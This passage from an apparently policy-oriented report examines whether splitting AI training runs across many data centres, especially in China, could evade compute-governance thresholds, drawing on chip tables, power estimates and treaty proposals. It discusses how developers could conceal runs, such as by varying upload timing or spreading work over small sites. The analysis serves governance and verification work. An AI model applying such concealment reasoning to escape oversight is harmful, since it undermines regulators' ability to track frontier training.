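Of the signs that could reveal a large training run, network traffic weakens the most. In the nine-cluster run, each cluster uploaded only about 2.4 terabytes a day. The telescope demonstration on China's research network moved as much data in 1.6 hours as one of these clusters uploaded in a month. Uploads at regular intervals could still reveal a run, but developers can vary the timing. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might recognize a split run from the amount of data and the addresses involved, if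 the companies share information with each other.

*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, describing the computing and bandwidth at each site of such a run as indistinguishable from other work. This fits the network traffic of the nine-cluster run, but not its computing. Anyone who can read the electricity meter or enter the building could tell a thousand accelerators running near full load for a month from ordinary web servers.

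*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training runs split across sites so small that no proposed rule would require their registration. Rahman concludes that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed computing threshold, though costs rise steeply with the size of the run and reach billions of dollars at 10²⁶ FLOP. The analysis extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number, so the cost estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain.

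Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to be of little use. He recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, memory limits for unregistered clusters, and inspections at short notice. Splitting a run makes some of these more effective, because more sites need more technicians, any of whom could report the run, and evidence found at one site can lead inspectors to others.

These measures work less well against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, and chip registries as moderately effective against states. This matters in China, where state-owned companies run the long-distance networks and many of the data centers. The Chinese government could probably find a large split run through its own operators and its monitoring platform. Foreign governments would need intelligence or an agreement that gave them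 access.

### Would a frontier-sized run still be visible?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about splitting training across data centers are overstated. They told the news site Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Each site would still be too large to hide, and connecting the sites would require conspicuous fiber construction.

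The fiber argument is convincing for the largest American scenario but weaker at China's current scale. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, even the smallest site draws 300 megawatts, and the links need about 120 pairs of fibers. Two sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus could train together over a single fiber pair, possibly one already in the ground. Such a link would appear in the operator's records but not in satellite images.

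The argument about chips is stronger. The next table gives estimates of how many Ascend 910Cs a 100-day run needs at 30% utilization, and how much power each site draws at 2 kilowatts per chip. Runs across several sites use local updates, with the same 94% efficiency and quality-loss rule as the earlier estimates. The last column compares the number of chips needed with the roughly 1.08 million 910Cs that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026.

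| Run size, FLOP | Sites | Chips in total | Power per site | Share of all 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 5,100 | 10 MW | 0.5% |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 51,000 | 100 MW | 5% |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 85,000 | 17 MW | 8% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 254,000 | 510 MW | 24% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 423,000 | 85 MW | 39% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 663,000 | 13 MW | 61% |

The EU's AI Act sets additional duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size fits into an ordinary 10-megawatt data center, so splitting it would hardly make it harder to detect. Splitting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, makes it noticeably harder to detect, because ten ordinary sites can replace one very large one.

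A run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, is much harder to conceal. A developer could spread it over 100 small sites, but would then need well over half of all 910Cs, an estimate that extrapolates far beyond any test. Even if spreading out the run caused no loss of efficiency, it would need almost a quarter of these chips.

Satellite images like those of Horinger also can't show whether a large site's chips are training a model or serving users. According to Chen, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, says a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips ran its GLM-5.3-Flash model during a stealth trial before release. From above, a cluster like that could look much the same if it were training a model.

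Reinforcement learning makes this distinction even harder to draw, because sites that generate answers for training do nearly the same work as sites that answer users. Transformer cites the shift toward reinforcement learning as the main reason its reassuring conclusion might not last.

### Proposed thresholds and the documented runs

A 2024 US proposal, since abandoned, would have required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second on connections faster than 300 Gbit/s. All nine clusters in the Chinese run together had about 3% of that capacity. At 16-bit precision, Horinger alone would fall just below the threshold. Two such campuses would exceed it, but they might count as one cluster only if they trained synchronously, since training with local updates can use a 100 Gbit/s line.

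The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants an international halt to superhuman AI development, has made a much stricter proposal. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links above 25 Gbit/s between machines, or are networked to work together.

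Most links in the nine-cluster run were at or below that speed. This would not have exempted the clusters, because even the smallest was about as fast as 230 H100s and would have needed registration on its own. The run also exceeded the proposed ban's limit by 40%. Under this treaty, inspectors would already know about all nine sites and would mainly have to find out whether they were working together.

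After MIRI's Rahman studied much smaller sites, the institute added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the draft. For Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes each, registration would start above 20 chips instead of about 48. MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of a secret run.

Such a low threshold means monitoring many sites. Li and colleagues cite Epoch AI data showing that about 85% of clusters have fewer than 10,000 accelerators. A regime that checked only larger clusters would therefore miss most clusters, though a much smaller share of total computing power.

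*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would install verification hardware in the data centers. For sites with domestic accelerators, that would require China's consent and probably Huawei's technical help.

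An organization was in charge of every documented Chinese run, so regulators have someone to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, as opposed to decentralized training, in which volunteers contribute chips without a central coordinator. Epoch AI finds that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold in size each year. If current trends continued, these runs would catch up with the largest ones in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that their developers can gather enough chips.
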